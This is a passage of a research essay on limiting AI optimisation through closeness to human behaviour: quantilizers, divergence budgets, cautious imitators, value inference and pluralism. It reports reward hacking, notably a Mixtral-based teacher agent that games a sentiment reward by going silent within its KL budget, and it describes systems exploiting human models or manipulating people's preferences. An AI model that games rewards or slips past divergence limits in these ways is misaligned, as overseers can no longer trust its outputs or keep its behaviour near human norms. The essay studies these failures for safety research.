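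*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very likely safe, but an agent that optimises as hard as it can may choose only among bad apples. Whoever sets up the quantilizer doesn't need to know which apple is rotten. MIRI explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the distribution it starts from, whatever the hidden costs of actions are, and that no other agent with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. An agent that made any action more than ten times likelier would break the guarantee if that action turned out to be the only costly one. The best an agent can do within this limit is make the highest-ranked actions exactly ten times likelier until their probabilities add up to 1.

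Developers already use a similar limit in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and a scoring model selects one. A response can be selected only if it is among the N, so selection can make it at most N times as likely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds the method vulnerable when the scoring model misjudges unusual responses, and adds a penalty for responses that look atypical.

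### What the cap costs

The cap applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a human researcher's plan would cure some disease with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer working from human plans will cure it with probability at most one in 100,000. It can do as well as a fairly lucky human, but not radically better. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a similar reason to doubt that limiting optimisation will be worthwhile, namely that it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where stronger planning would be harmless.

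A smaller q makes the agent more capable but weakens the protection. In the running example, people sabotage a task one time in a thousand. If a faulty utility function ranks sabotage highest, a 0.1-quantilizer sabotages the task 1% of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer sabotages it every time.

Repeated decisions cause the same problem. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a catastrophe requires six particular choices in a row, and people make each of them one time in ten. People would make all six one time in a million, but a 0.1-quantilizer that makes each choice separately and ranks those choices highest will make all six every time. Quantilizing the whole plan restores the tenfold cap. But the agent then has to compare complete plans, and the top tenth of human plans may not be much better than the rest.

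MIRI also considers whether an agent that doesn't fully optimise might build another agent that does. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do. That was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, because people routinely hand tasks to AI agents, so delegating to a powerful optimiser is no longer bizarre by human standards.

A quantilizer can also satisfy the guarantee about harm and still do worse than people do. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into the part that the utility function measures and the part that it leaves out. Suppose nine in ten ordinary human actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1, and the other tenth have an unmeasured harm of 9, so the average is zero. If the utility function ranks the harmful tenth highest, a 0.1-quantilizer picks only those actions and loses 9 every time. Harmful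 actions become ten times likelier, which the guarantee allows, and the beneficial actions that used to offset them are never chosen.

Carey shows that quantilizers have the best guarantee when the unmeasured benefits have an upper limit. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The last case seems closest to an AI system acting freely in the world, where ordinary actions can have large consequences, good or bad.

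Carey's experiments had mixed results. In each of three simple games, the agent received a misleading reward. Hopper, for example, simulates a one-legged robot. The reward was for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it fell over. Quantilizers did better than reward maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, and one of those, Video Pinball, was the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The agents had only a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations to learn from, so they only roughly approximated true quantilizers.

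### Why a good model of people may not be enough

*Embedded Agency* asks where the trusted distribution comes from. In practice it comes from a model trained on human behaviour, and closeness to the model doesn't guarantee closeness to the people, because relative entropy doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking system will be able to exploit even an ideal model in unfamiliar situations.

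Their ideal model is a form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that covers every policy a computer program could follow. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits, so simpler policies start with more weight. The model then updates these weights by Bayes' rule, using the observed actions of trusted humans. Now suppose something unprecedented happens. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the first time that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

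For every program that imitates the humans, there is another that behaves identically until the unprecedented event and then pursues as much reward as it can. The second program is L bits longer. The extra bits describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy, along with a technical quantity involving the reward target and the probability of the history so far. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−L) times the first one's. Past data has not changed that ratio, because both programs have made identical predictions so far.

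When the event happens, the model therefore gives at least a 2^(−L) share of its weight to programs that start pursuing reward at that point. A system that adopts their policy has a reverse divergence from the model of at most L bits, or about 0.69L nats, over the rest of its lifetime. Until the event, the system can copy the model and use none of its divergence budget. The result holds even if the humans would never behave this way.

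Cohen and colleagues don't calculate L. Suppose it were 1,000 bits, a short length for a program that searches for good policies. The system would need up to 693 nats of divergence, so the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime budget of 10 nats is unsafe. But spread over a million later actions, that is only about 0.0007 nats per action. The theorem is therefore most worrying for long-lived systems whose developers set a limit per action.

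More data helps with this only because simple events stop being unprecedented, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. As an illustration, Cohen and colleagues invite the reader to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with the simplest one in their second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the trillionth action is easy to describe however many actions came before it.

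The proof somewhat overstates the danger because it allows the simplest event to lie arbitrarily far in the future, possibly long after a real system has stopped running. Still, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether anything like this happens with a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by a copy of Mixtral. After each of the student's replies, a small separate model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An empty reply got a neutral score of 0.5.

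The reference was Mixtral itself, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. The researchers first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per token, but couldn't find a good setting because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had discovered a high-scoring strategy or didn't learn at all. They therefore built the agent so that it could not exceed its budget. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, though the researchers discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

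With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply earned half a point. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it spent nearly all its budget on moving towards silence, with moderate success. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
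|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral v. 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat v. 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came in its first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The same weakness makes a language model treat its own guess as if a well-informed author had written it.

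Cohen and colleagues say that developers should count total divergence rather than divergence per token. When they doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teachers and rose for the 20-nat teachers. A developer who looked only at the per-token average would have thought that the agents had become more like Mixtral.

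The silent teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral, but it may have been further from real teachers. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, an agent that always did this would be more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data. This conclusion seems right for an agent that is nearly always silent, but nobody measured the human rate, and the argument weakens quickly for less consistent agents. If an agent fell silent in only half its conversations, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion to support the same conclusion.

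Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. The theory predicts that a system will find a policy that is simple because it maximises reward. Silence is simple for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't confirm this prediction. It does show that a system can turn a base model towards simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small divergence. The theory also concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can build, but Cohen and colleagues argue that if such a careful reasoner fails, we should be wary of more careful machine learning systems too.

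A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggests a possible way to detect strange behaviour that has a low divergence. A short summary of the behaviour, such as "the teacher ignored the student", might still look strange even if no single token was very surprising. The commenter notes that somebody would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability. The idea is promising because it compares events that people care about, but it would depend on the summaries being honest and on the model correctly estimating how rare those events are among people.

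### References that move or include accidents

More recent work in robotics gives two further reasons not to treat closeness as safety. First, some methods compare a policy with its own previous version at each update instead of with a fixed reference, so the policy can drift far from its starting point through small updates. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), which adapts pretrained robot controllers, illustrates this with a bell curve whose centre moves 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction at every update. Each update has a divergence of only 0.005 nats, and 100 of them add up to 0.5 nats. But the divergence from the original curve is then 50 nats, because it grows with the square of the distance. Second, the paper notes that even a fixed limit on the controller's inputs would not rule out collisions or excessive force without further assumptions about the robot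 and its surroundings.

The reference may also contain the behaviour a developer wants to prevent. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points out that methods which learn from recorded data usually keep a system near the policy that produced the data, but don't assume that the data are free of unsafe states. If the data come from drivers who sometimes crashed, a system that stays close to their behaviour may crash too. The paper instead uses closeness to keep a system within a set of states already known to be safe. This makes sense for a robot arm in a marked-off area, but for a general assistant somebody would first have to define which states are safe.

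### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A system would then avoid any action unless it was sure that a trusted person might take it. The method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action.

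Suppose the imitator considers two models of a person plausible. The first assigns probability 0.7 to helping, 0.299 to declining and 0.001 to sabotage, and the second assigns 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it helps with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.299 and never sabotages. These add up to 0.899, and with the remaining probability of 0.101 it asks the person what to do. An ordinary Bayesian model that weighted the two equally would sabotage one time in 2,000, and a system allowed to diverge from that model by 7.6 nats could sabotage every time.

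If the imitator's set of plausible models includes the true description of the person, the lowest probability those models assign to an action can't exceed the true probability. A system's reverse divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. In particular, the divergence from the imitator is infinite if the system has any chance of doing something the person would never do.

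This restores the guarantee that a developer would have if they could compare the system with people directly, but that guarantee is loose. A budget of 10 nats still allows the system to take an action 76% of the time that a human would take one time in a million. A developer could in principle do better by limiting how much more likely any plan can become, as a quantilizer does. For example, if every plan is at most ten times as likely under the system as under the cautious imitator, it is also at most ten times as likely as under the person.

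The imitator uses a threshold, α, to choose which models to consider. It ranks the models from most to least likely and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. The probability that the true model is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, an α of one in 100 million makes that probability at least 99%. But nobody knows w in advance, and a smaller α keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement and more questions.

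Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. With three possible actions and the values above, the worst-case limit on this sum is about 7 × 10^31, which is too large to usefully forecast how often a real system would ask.

Their toy example is more encouraging. In it, an imitator learns to act like a travel agency employee who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation on roughly 12,300 of those steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests alone. However, the true model was among the possible models from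 the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recognise is unrealistic for many real demonstrators.

The method remains theoretical for language models. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently, and that no leading model works this way. They think that training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might help, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might make the same mistake. The method also needs people on call, and in the extreme case the imitator might refuse to do anything. Even if the method works, they expect "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

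Agents may be unable to avoid catastrophe without some help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can consult a mentor but never see how close they came to disaster. In ordinary learning problems, an agent can make many mistakes and still succeed if its average error falls to zero. Here a single mistake can be irreparable, so the total risk has to fall to zero. The paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a steady rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

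They also find conditions under which an agent can do almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. An adversary who chooses every distance can prevent an agent from learning that rule, but the agent can learn it if the distances are somewhat random. An action the mentor takes in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones. This method requires new situations to resemble ones the mentor has already handled, but unlike the cautious imitator, it doesn't have to weigh every possible model of the mentor.

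## What does a human distribution leave out about values?

Even a distribution that gave exactly how often people take each action in each situation would omit much of what people value. It would not show how bad an action is, whether the people who took it approve of it, or what they were trying to achieve.

### How bad an action is

In the running example, people help with probability 0.7, decline with probability 0.299 and sabotage the task with probability 0.001. Consider two systems that depart from this reference in different ways:

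| System | Help | Decline | Sabotage | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotages more | 0.69 | 0.299 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Declines more | 0.55 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.047 |

One system sabotages eleven times as often as people do, while the other is only less helpful. Almost anyone would rather use the second, but the first is closer to the human distribution as measured by relative entropy in both directions.

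As in the pharmacist example, the formula doesn't account for what the outcomes mean. If the third response were "reply in verse" instead of sabotage, every number in the table would stay the same.

A defender of the measure could reply that rarity is a rough guide to seriousness, since people rarely do terrible things. This is partly right. Moving one percentage point of probability from helping to sabotage gives a reverse divergence of 0.016 nats, while moving the same amount from helping to declining gives only 0.0002, so the penalty for sabotage is about 70 times larger. But a shift to verse would get the same penalty as sabotage if verse were equally rare, and common acts that kill people, such as speeding, get only a small one.

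Another option is to add the missing information. The optimal-transport penalty that Na and colleagues tested lets its user choose how far apart different actions are. It ranks the saboteur as worse if sabotage is set more than 15 times as far from helping as declining is. The user has to supply that number, and the penalty still measures only distance from human behavior. A system that never sabotages, and helps slightly more instead, is exactly as far from people as one that sabotages twice as often as they do and helps slightly less.

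Counting disagreements about values has the same weakness as counting departures in behaviour. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two kinds of unnecessary turn, and 0 to the crash that happens if both trains turn. An agent that agrees about everything except the crash, which it values at 1, will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, a test that allows even one disagreement can pass an agent that would bring about the worst outcome if it were powerful enough. Ten switches have 1,024 arrangements, so even a disagreement rate of 0.1%, or about one arrangement, is too high. The theorem concerns agents that optimise, so it doesn't apply to a system that only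 copies people.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale that does measure severity. The upper end is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The lower end is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which is usually far lower because it includes none of the improvements people have made to the world. The scale distinguishes a disappointment from a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase ends up just below the upper end, while an agent that undoes most of what people have built ends up near the lower one. But both ends are averages of a reward function that represents human preferences. Developers hoped that using a human reference would make such a function unnecessary.

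### Whether people approve of what they do

People often do things they regret. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as having several layers: immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and abstract values. These can conflict, and people give too much weight to immediate gratification at the expense of their longer-term goals. A record of behaviour shows which preference a person acted on each time, but not which one they think they should have acted on.

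*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If she makes the first request once and the second a hundred times, a system that matches her behaviour will give far more weight to the second. We can't tell from the counts whether she has changed her mind or is doing exactly what she wanted the assistant to prevent.

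Common conduct can also be wrong even if nobody regrets it. Suppose nine in ten landlords reject qualified applicants from a particular ethnic group. An automated letting agent that rejects them at the same rate has a divergence of zero. An agent that always accepts them has a reverse divergence of 2.3 nats, about 140 times that of the saboteur, and an infinite forward divergence.

The victims' behaviour can also mislead. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, risk and standing up for themselves. If women at a company seldom ask for a pay rise because managers punished those who did, an assistant that imitates how they negotiate will seldom ask for one either.

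Mistakes cancel out over many people when different people make different ones, as happened with the chess network that outplayed the people it learned from. But when most people make the same mistake, as the landlords do, choosing the most popular action makes the problem worse, because the letting agent would then reject every applicant from the group.

### One behaviour, many possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a developer cannot use behaviour alone to separate what people are trying to do from their lapses. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

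Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one possible planner simply produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Suppose a gardener waters the roses every morning. Here are four explanations:

| What the gardener wants | How the gardener plans |
|---|---|
| Healthy roses | Sensibly, with some human mistakes |
| Nothing at all | Waters the roses whatever the goal |
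| To do exactly what the gardener does, for its own sake | Takes whichever action is most rewarding right now |
| Dead roses | Gets everything backwards |

All four predict the same behaviour, in every situation, so watching the gardener for longer doesn't help.

Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third explanations are close to this minimum, because a short program can construct them from the policy. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only flips the sign of the reward and flips it back in the planner.

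The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the second and third, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' preferences would have to include how strong the bias is in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex but don't prove it, and they assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

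A system that copies the gardener exactly avoids the problem. The four explanations share one policy, so the system waters the roses every morning and never has to choose between explanations. It does have to choose if it tries to improve on the gardener. Suppose it notices a disease that the gardener has missed. If the gardener wants healthy roses, the system should treat the disease. If the gardener wants to carry on exactly as before, it should keep watering the roses and leave the disease alone. If the gardener wants the roses dead, it should leave the disease alone and stop watering.

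Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, also locates the difficulty in finding a policy better than the one being learned from. This requires separating the good part of human decisions from the bad, and a model that predicts the decisions doesn't show which part is which. Armstrong and Mindermann note that developers often prefer reward learning to imitation when a system must outperform people or work in new environments, which is when the ambiguity matters. They show how much it can matter by applying an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever policy a system adopts, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

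Real imitators don't avoid the problem completely, because they learn from limited records and have to guess the rest of the policy. The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that a system might learn a person's way of planning without its limits. Someone who plans a few years ahead and someone who plans for the next thousand years could behave identically in the records but very differently once they had more power.

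One answer is to assume something about how people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends resource rationality, the view that apparently irrational behaviour often comes from using limited time and attention sensibly. For example, habits save people the effort of planning. A system that assumed this would prefer the sensible gardener to the backwards one, and would learn more from decisions people had thought about longer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider related ideas, but think explaining human biases this way would be extremely difficult in practice.

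People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A developer could build in a few of these and learn the rest from data, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that values are unknowable. Adding people's statements about their goals to the data wouldn't remove the need for these assumptions, since speech is also behaviour, and a system has to assume that people are mostly sincere.

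### Means and ends

Even if people plan sensibly, a step towards a goal is easy to mistake for the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if the person likes them, but should look for healthier ice cream if the person loves ice cream and chose vegetables to be healthy.

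They prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous, using an environment with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave it has a small probability ε of taking the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and always leads back to the common state. If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, an agent that always tries to move on averages a reward of 1.12. The worst policy is to reach the intermediate state and stay there, which averages −1.

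The value of a state, as opposed to its reward, measures how well things will go from there on. The intermediate step has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. Now suppose an agent maximises a proxy reward that mixes the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of confusion. With the numbers above, a β of 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay at the intermediate step forever. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a β of 0.003 is enough. The theorem says that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent gets the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

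A standard way of learning rewards from human choices can cause this confusion. Suppose people choose between two possible next states by considering what each will lead to, but the method treats their choices as if they considered only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, the method then learns the value in place of the reward, the most extreme confusion possible. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

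The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar failures where the best states are hard to revisit and the states leading to them are easy to stay in. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward comes from comparing transcripts of human therapists. It might keep getting patients to resist a compulsion for a minute without ever curing them, because a cured patient would leave.

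A system that copies people would not get stuck in this way, because people move on. But how often people are in a state doesn't show whether they value it or only pass through it to reach something else. Someone who follows the best policy in the first version of the example spends 88% of the time in the common state and about 6% in each of the others, so the unpleasant step is exactly as common as the goal. A more capable system that can leave the common state at the first attempt could spend a third of its time at the goal, for an average reward of 6.3. If it matched the human distribution over states instead, it would deliberately wait in the common state and average only 1.12. Matching actions works better here, since people always try to move on, but only because their actions happen to still be the best ones for a more capable system.

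### Situations that no person has faced

Some situations have no human reference. Nobody has had to coordinate a million copies of themselves, or decide what to do after reading every message in a large company in one afternoon. The forward divergence gives such situations no weight, and the reverse divergence has to rely on a model's estimate of what people would do.

The records can also mislead by showing too little wrongdoing. Billion-dollar thefts are rare, but few people have had the opportunity to commit one. A low rate of theft among people who couldn't have stolen much is weak evidence about what they would do with a superhuman system's abilities.

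A limit on the reverse divergence might keep a system out of these situations, because getting into them would normally require actions that people don't take. This seems right for a single dramatic act, but it is less clear for many ordinary ones. Writing a persuasive email is normal human behaviour, and a system that wrote ten million in an hour might do nothing unusual in any one of them. If the reference included timing, the divergence would be large, but the limit would then also stop the system from doing useful work faster than a person.

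The system could also get human data where there were none by asking people what to do, as the cautious imitator described earlier does. But a person's answer is only useful if they understand the question. If someone has ten minutes to approve a 4,000-page contract, their answer may have very little to do with their values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that imitating human moral judgements may be enough for most everyday situations, but doubts that it will work far from past experience. It suggests that developers use formal theories of argument to derive consistent conclusions from an initial set of human judgements, then train systems on those conclusions. This could extend human morality to new cases, but the training target would then include judgements that no human had made, and its quality would depend on the developer's choice of theory.

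### A reference that moves

So far the human reference has stayed fixed, but if developers keep collecting new data, the system can also move closer to people by changing them. Suppose that doctors tell terminally ill patients plainly that they are dying in 60% of cases and are evasive in the rest. A system that drafts the doctors' letters to these patients is plain in only 10%. Its reverse divergence from the doctors is 0.551 nats. After a year of relying on these drafts, the doctors are plain in only 15% of cases, and the divergence has dropped to 0.011 nats. The system hasn't improved, and patients now learn less about their condition.

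Training on a fixed dataset gives a system no incentive to change people, because nothing it does can alter the data. The change in the doctors is a side effect. The system does have an incentive if the developer trains it over a long period and scores it against people's current behaviour, because changing people is then one way to get a better score.

Carroll and colleagues study the same problem for rewards. In one example, Bob does not initially want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Converting him gives a reward of −100 at first, and each later conspiracy theory gives +100 because the converted Bob enjoys it. A system that maximises Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

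They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. Several correspond to choices about a human reference:

| Whose preferences count | Equivalent choice of human reference | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Data that developers keep updating | The system may gain by changing people |
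| The person at the start | Data from a fixed date | Old views may become permanent |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Data from people it has not influenced | No allowance for improvements that the system could bring about |
| The person with the "correct" preferences | An idealised human | Somebody has to decide what is correct |

Fixing the date of the human reference removes the direct incentive to change people, but a system that copied the people of 1950 today would have many views that their grandchildren reject. Carroll and colleagues also show that maximising a person's original preferences can still change the person. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though he is unhappy.

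Data from people whom the system has not influenced would be better in principle, but such people are hard to find once most people use the system or talk to others who do. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. Clickbait gets an immediate response and damages trust later, so a recommender system that plans one step ahead would choose it, even though one that plans further ahead might not. Under the most cautious proposal, influence is acceptable only if every version of the person the system could produce would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

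Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how systems influence people's preferences, not just try to satisfy them. Among other things, they want people to endorse changes in their values on reflection, and they want those changes not to result from manipulation. This seems a better aim than preventing all influence, since a good teacher changes what students care about. But it requires a standard for telling good influence from bad, and divergence can be low after either. Kanwal and Tran also note that asking about preferences can change them. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

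### Would a better reference fix this?

The main defence against these objections is that human records contain moral knowledge as well as conduct. People write apologies, court judgments, advice columns and novels about guilt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that by imitating such text, language models learn the meaning of many evaluative words and can do at least basic moral reasoning. On this view, the developer only needs to pick a better part of humanity to match.

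The premise seems right, but knowing what is good is different from doing it. A system that matched ordinary people perfectly would condemn lying as often as they do, and lie as often too. So a lot depends on how the developer picks out the better part of the human distribution.

The simplest choice of reference is a group of trusted people. This deals with the landlords if the developer recruits fair ones, and with sabotage if the trusted people never commit it. It doesn't distinguish between two acts that trusted people do equally rarely, such as being curt with a colleague and overlooking a fatal drug interaction.

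Choosing trusted people requires a judgement about values, but it is much easier than writing a utility function. Parents can choose a good babysitter without being able to write down everything that makes one good. They rely on the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must have, without needing to state them. A human reference has this advantage only while the system does the sort of things that trusted people do, in situations those people understand.

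Reflective judgement goes further, to what people would want if they had more information and time to think. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this a partial solution. It works well when people's preferences change because they learn something, for example that a food is making them ill, but less well when their values change, because the later values may be no better informed than the earlier ones. People may also have adapted to oppression or addiction, and it isn't obvious how to tell which changes are legitimate.

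The results of reflection also depend on how people reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. In another study they cite, Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices in a well-known puzzle about gambling were rational, then argued for one answer, and some participants changed their minds. A developer who wants a distribution of reflective judgements therefore has to decide which arguments people will hear, in what order, and when they have thought long enough, and each decision could change the reference.

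An idealised human would be the most ambitious choice. Philosophers have proposed defining what is right by how an ideal observer would react, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI system do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. The post *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* objects that such a system might override what people want now. It favours an AI system that supplies accurate information and leaves people to revise their own values, with each side about equally likely to persuade the other. A commenter replies that this ends up close to Yudkowsky's idea, because it would still allow manipulating people with extremely dangerous values.

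Using an idealised human as the reference brings back almost all of the specification problem, because there are no records of such a person to learn from. Carroll and colleagues argue similarly that maximising the correct reward function is not a problem, but that identifying it requires a normative choice. Specifying the idealised reference would be as hard as specifying a utility function, and using relative entropy to match it would not make this easier.

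*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a more modest alternative, aligning a system with the standards of its role. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what the user wants, admits that some choices are hard, lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. The paper argues that existing methods already do something like this, because the people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which ones they would personally enjoy.

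This idea also fits a human reference quite well. A developer can ask people to act as good assistants and then train a model to match what they do, which is roughly how supervised fine-tuning works. The instructions and the choice of people still specify values, but only for one role rather than for everything that matters. The paper argues that the people affected should negotiate the standards for each role, but those people want different things.

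## Whose distribution should be the reference?

A model can deal with disagreement by reproducing it. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer with the same probability as a chosen population does. They contrast this with Overton pluralism, where the model presents every reasonable answer at once, and steerable pluralism, where it answers from the perspective the user requests.

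Suppose 60% of people want a new airport and 40% oppose it. If users ask whether the airport should go ahead, a distributionally pluralistic system answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, so its relative entropy to the population is zero. An Overton-pluralistic system gives the case for and against in every answer.

A system that matches the population's distribution of answers resembles the population as a whole, but no individual in it. When 60% of people give one answer and 40% give another, someone who asks the system twice gets contradictory answers 48% of the time, while most people would repeat themselves. A randomly chosen user also agrees with the system's answer 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always gave the majority's answer.

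Related questions make the mismatch worse. Suppose a survey asks three questions about the airport, and everyone who answers yes to one answers yes to all. A system that matches the human distribution on each question but answers them independently gives a consistent set of answers only 28% of the time. Its forward divergence is zero on each question but 1.35 nats on the three jointly. Its joint reverse divergence is infinite, because no person gives mixed answers. The system could fix this by drawing one person's views at the start of a conversation and keeping to them, but the usual benchmarks score one question at a time and wouldn't detect the difference.

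### The first opinion benchmarks

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It compares the probabilities that nine models gave to each answer with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" compares the answers of models and people to survey questions using a Wasserstein distance, converted to a score where 1 is a perfect match. It uses this distance rather than KL divergence because survey answers usually have an order, which KL divergence ignores.

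Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Models tuned on human feedback tended to do worse than base models. The base model davinci scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals and 0.772 for similarity to very conservative people, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661. The tuned model was closer to liberals than to very conservative people, but it matched both groups less well than the base model did. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and no group is that uniform. Prompting models to answer as members of a group helped only modestly.

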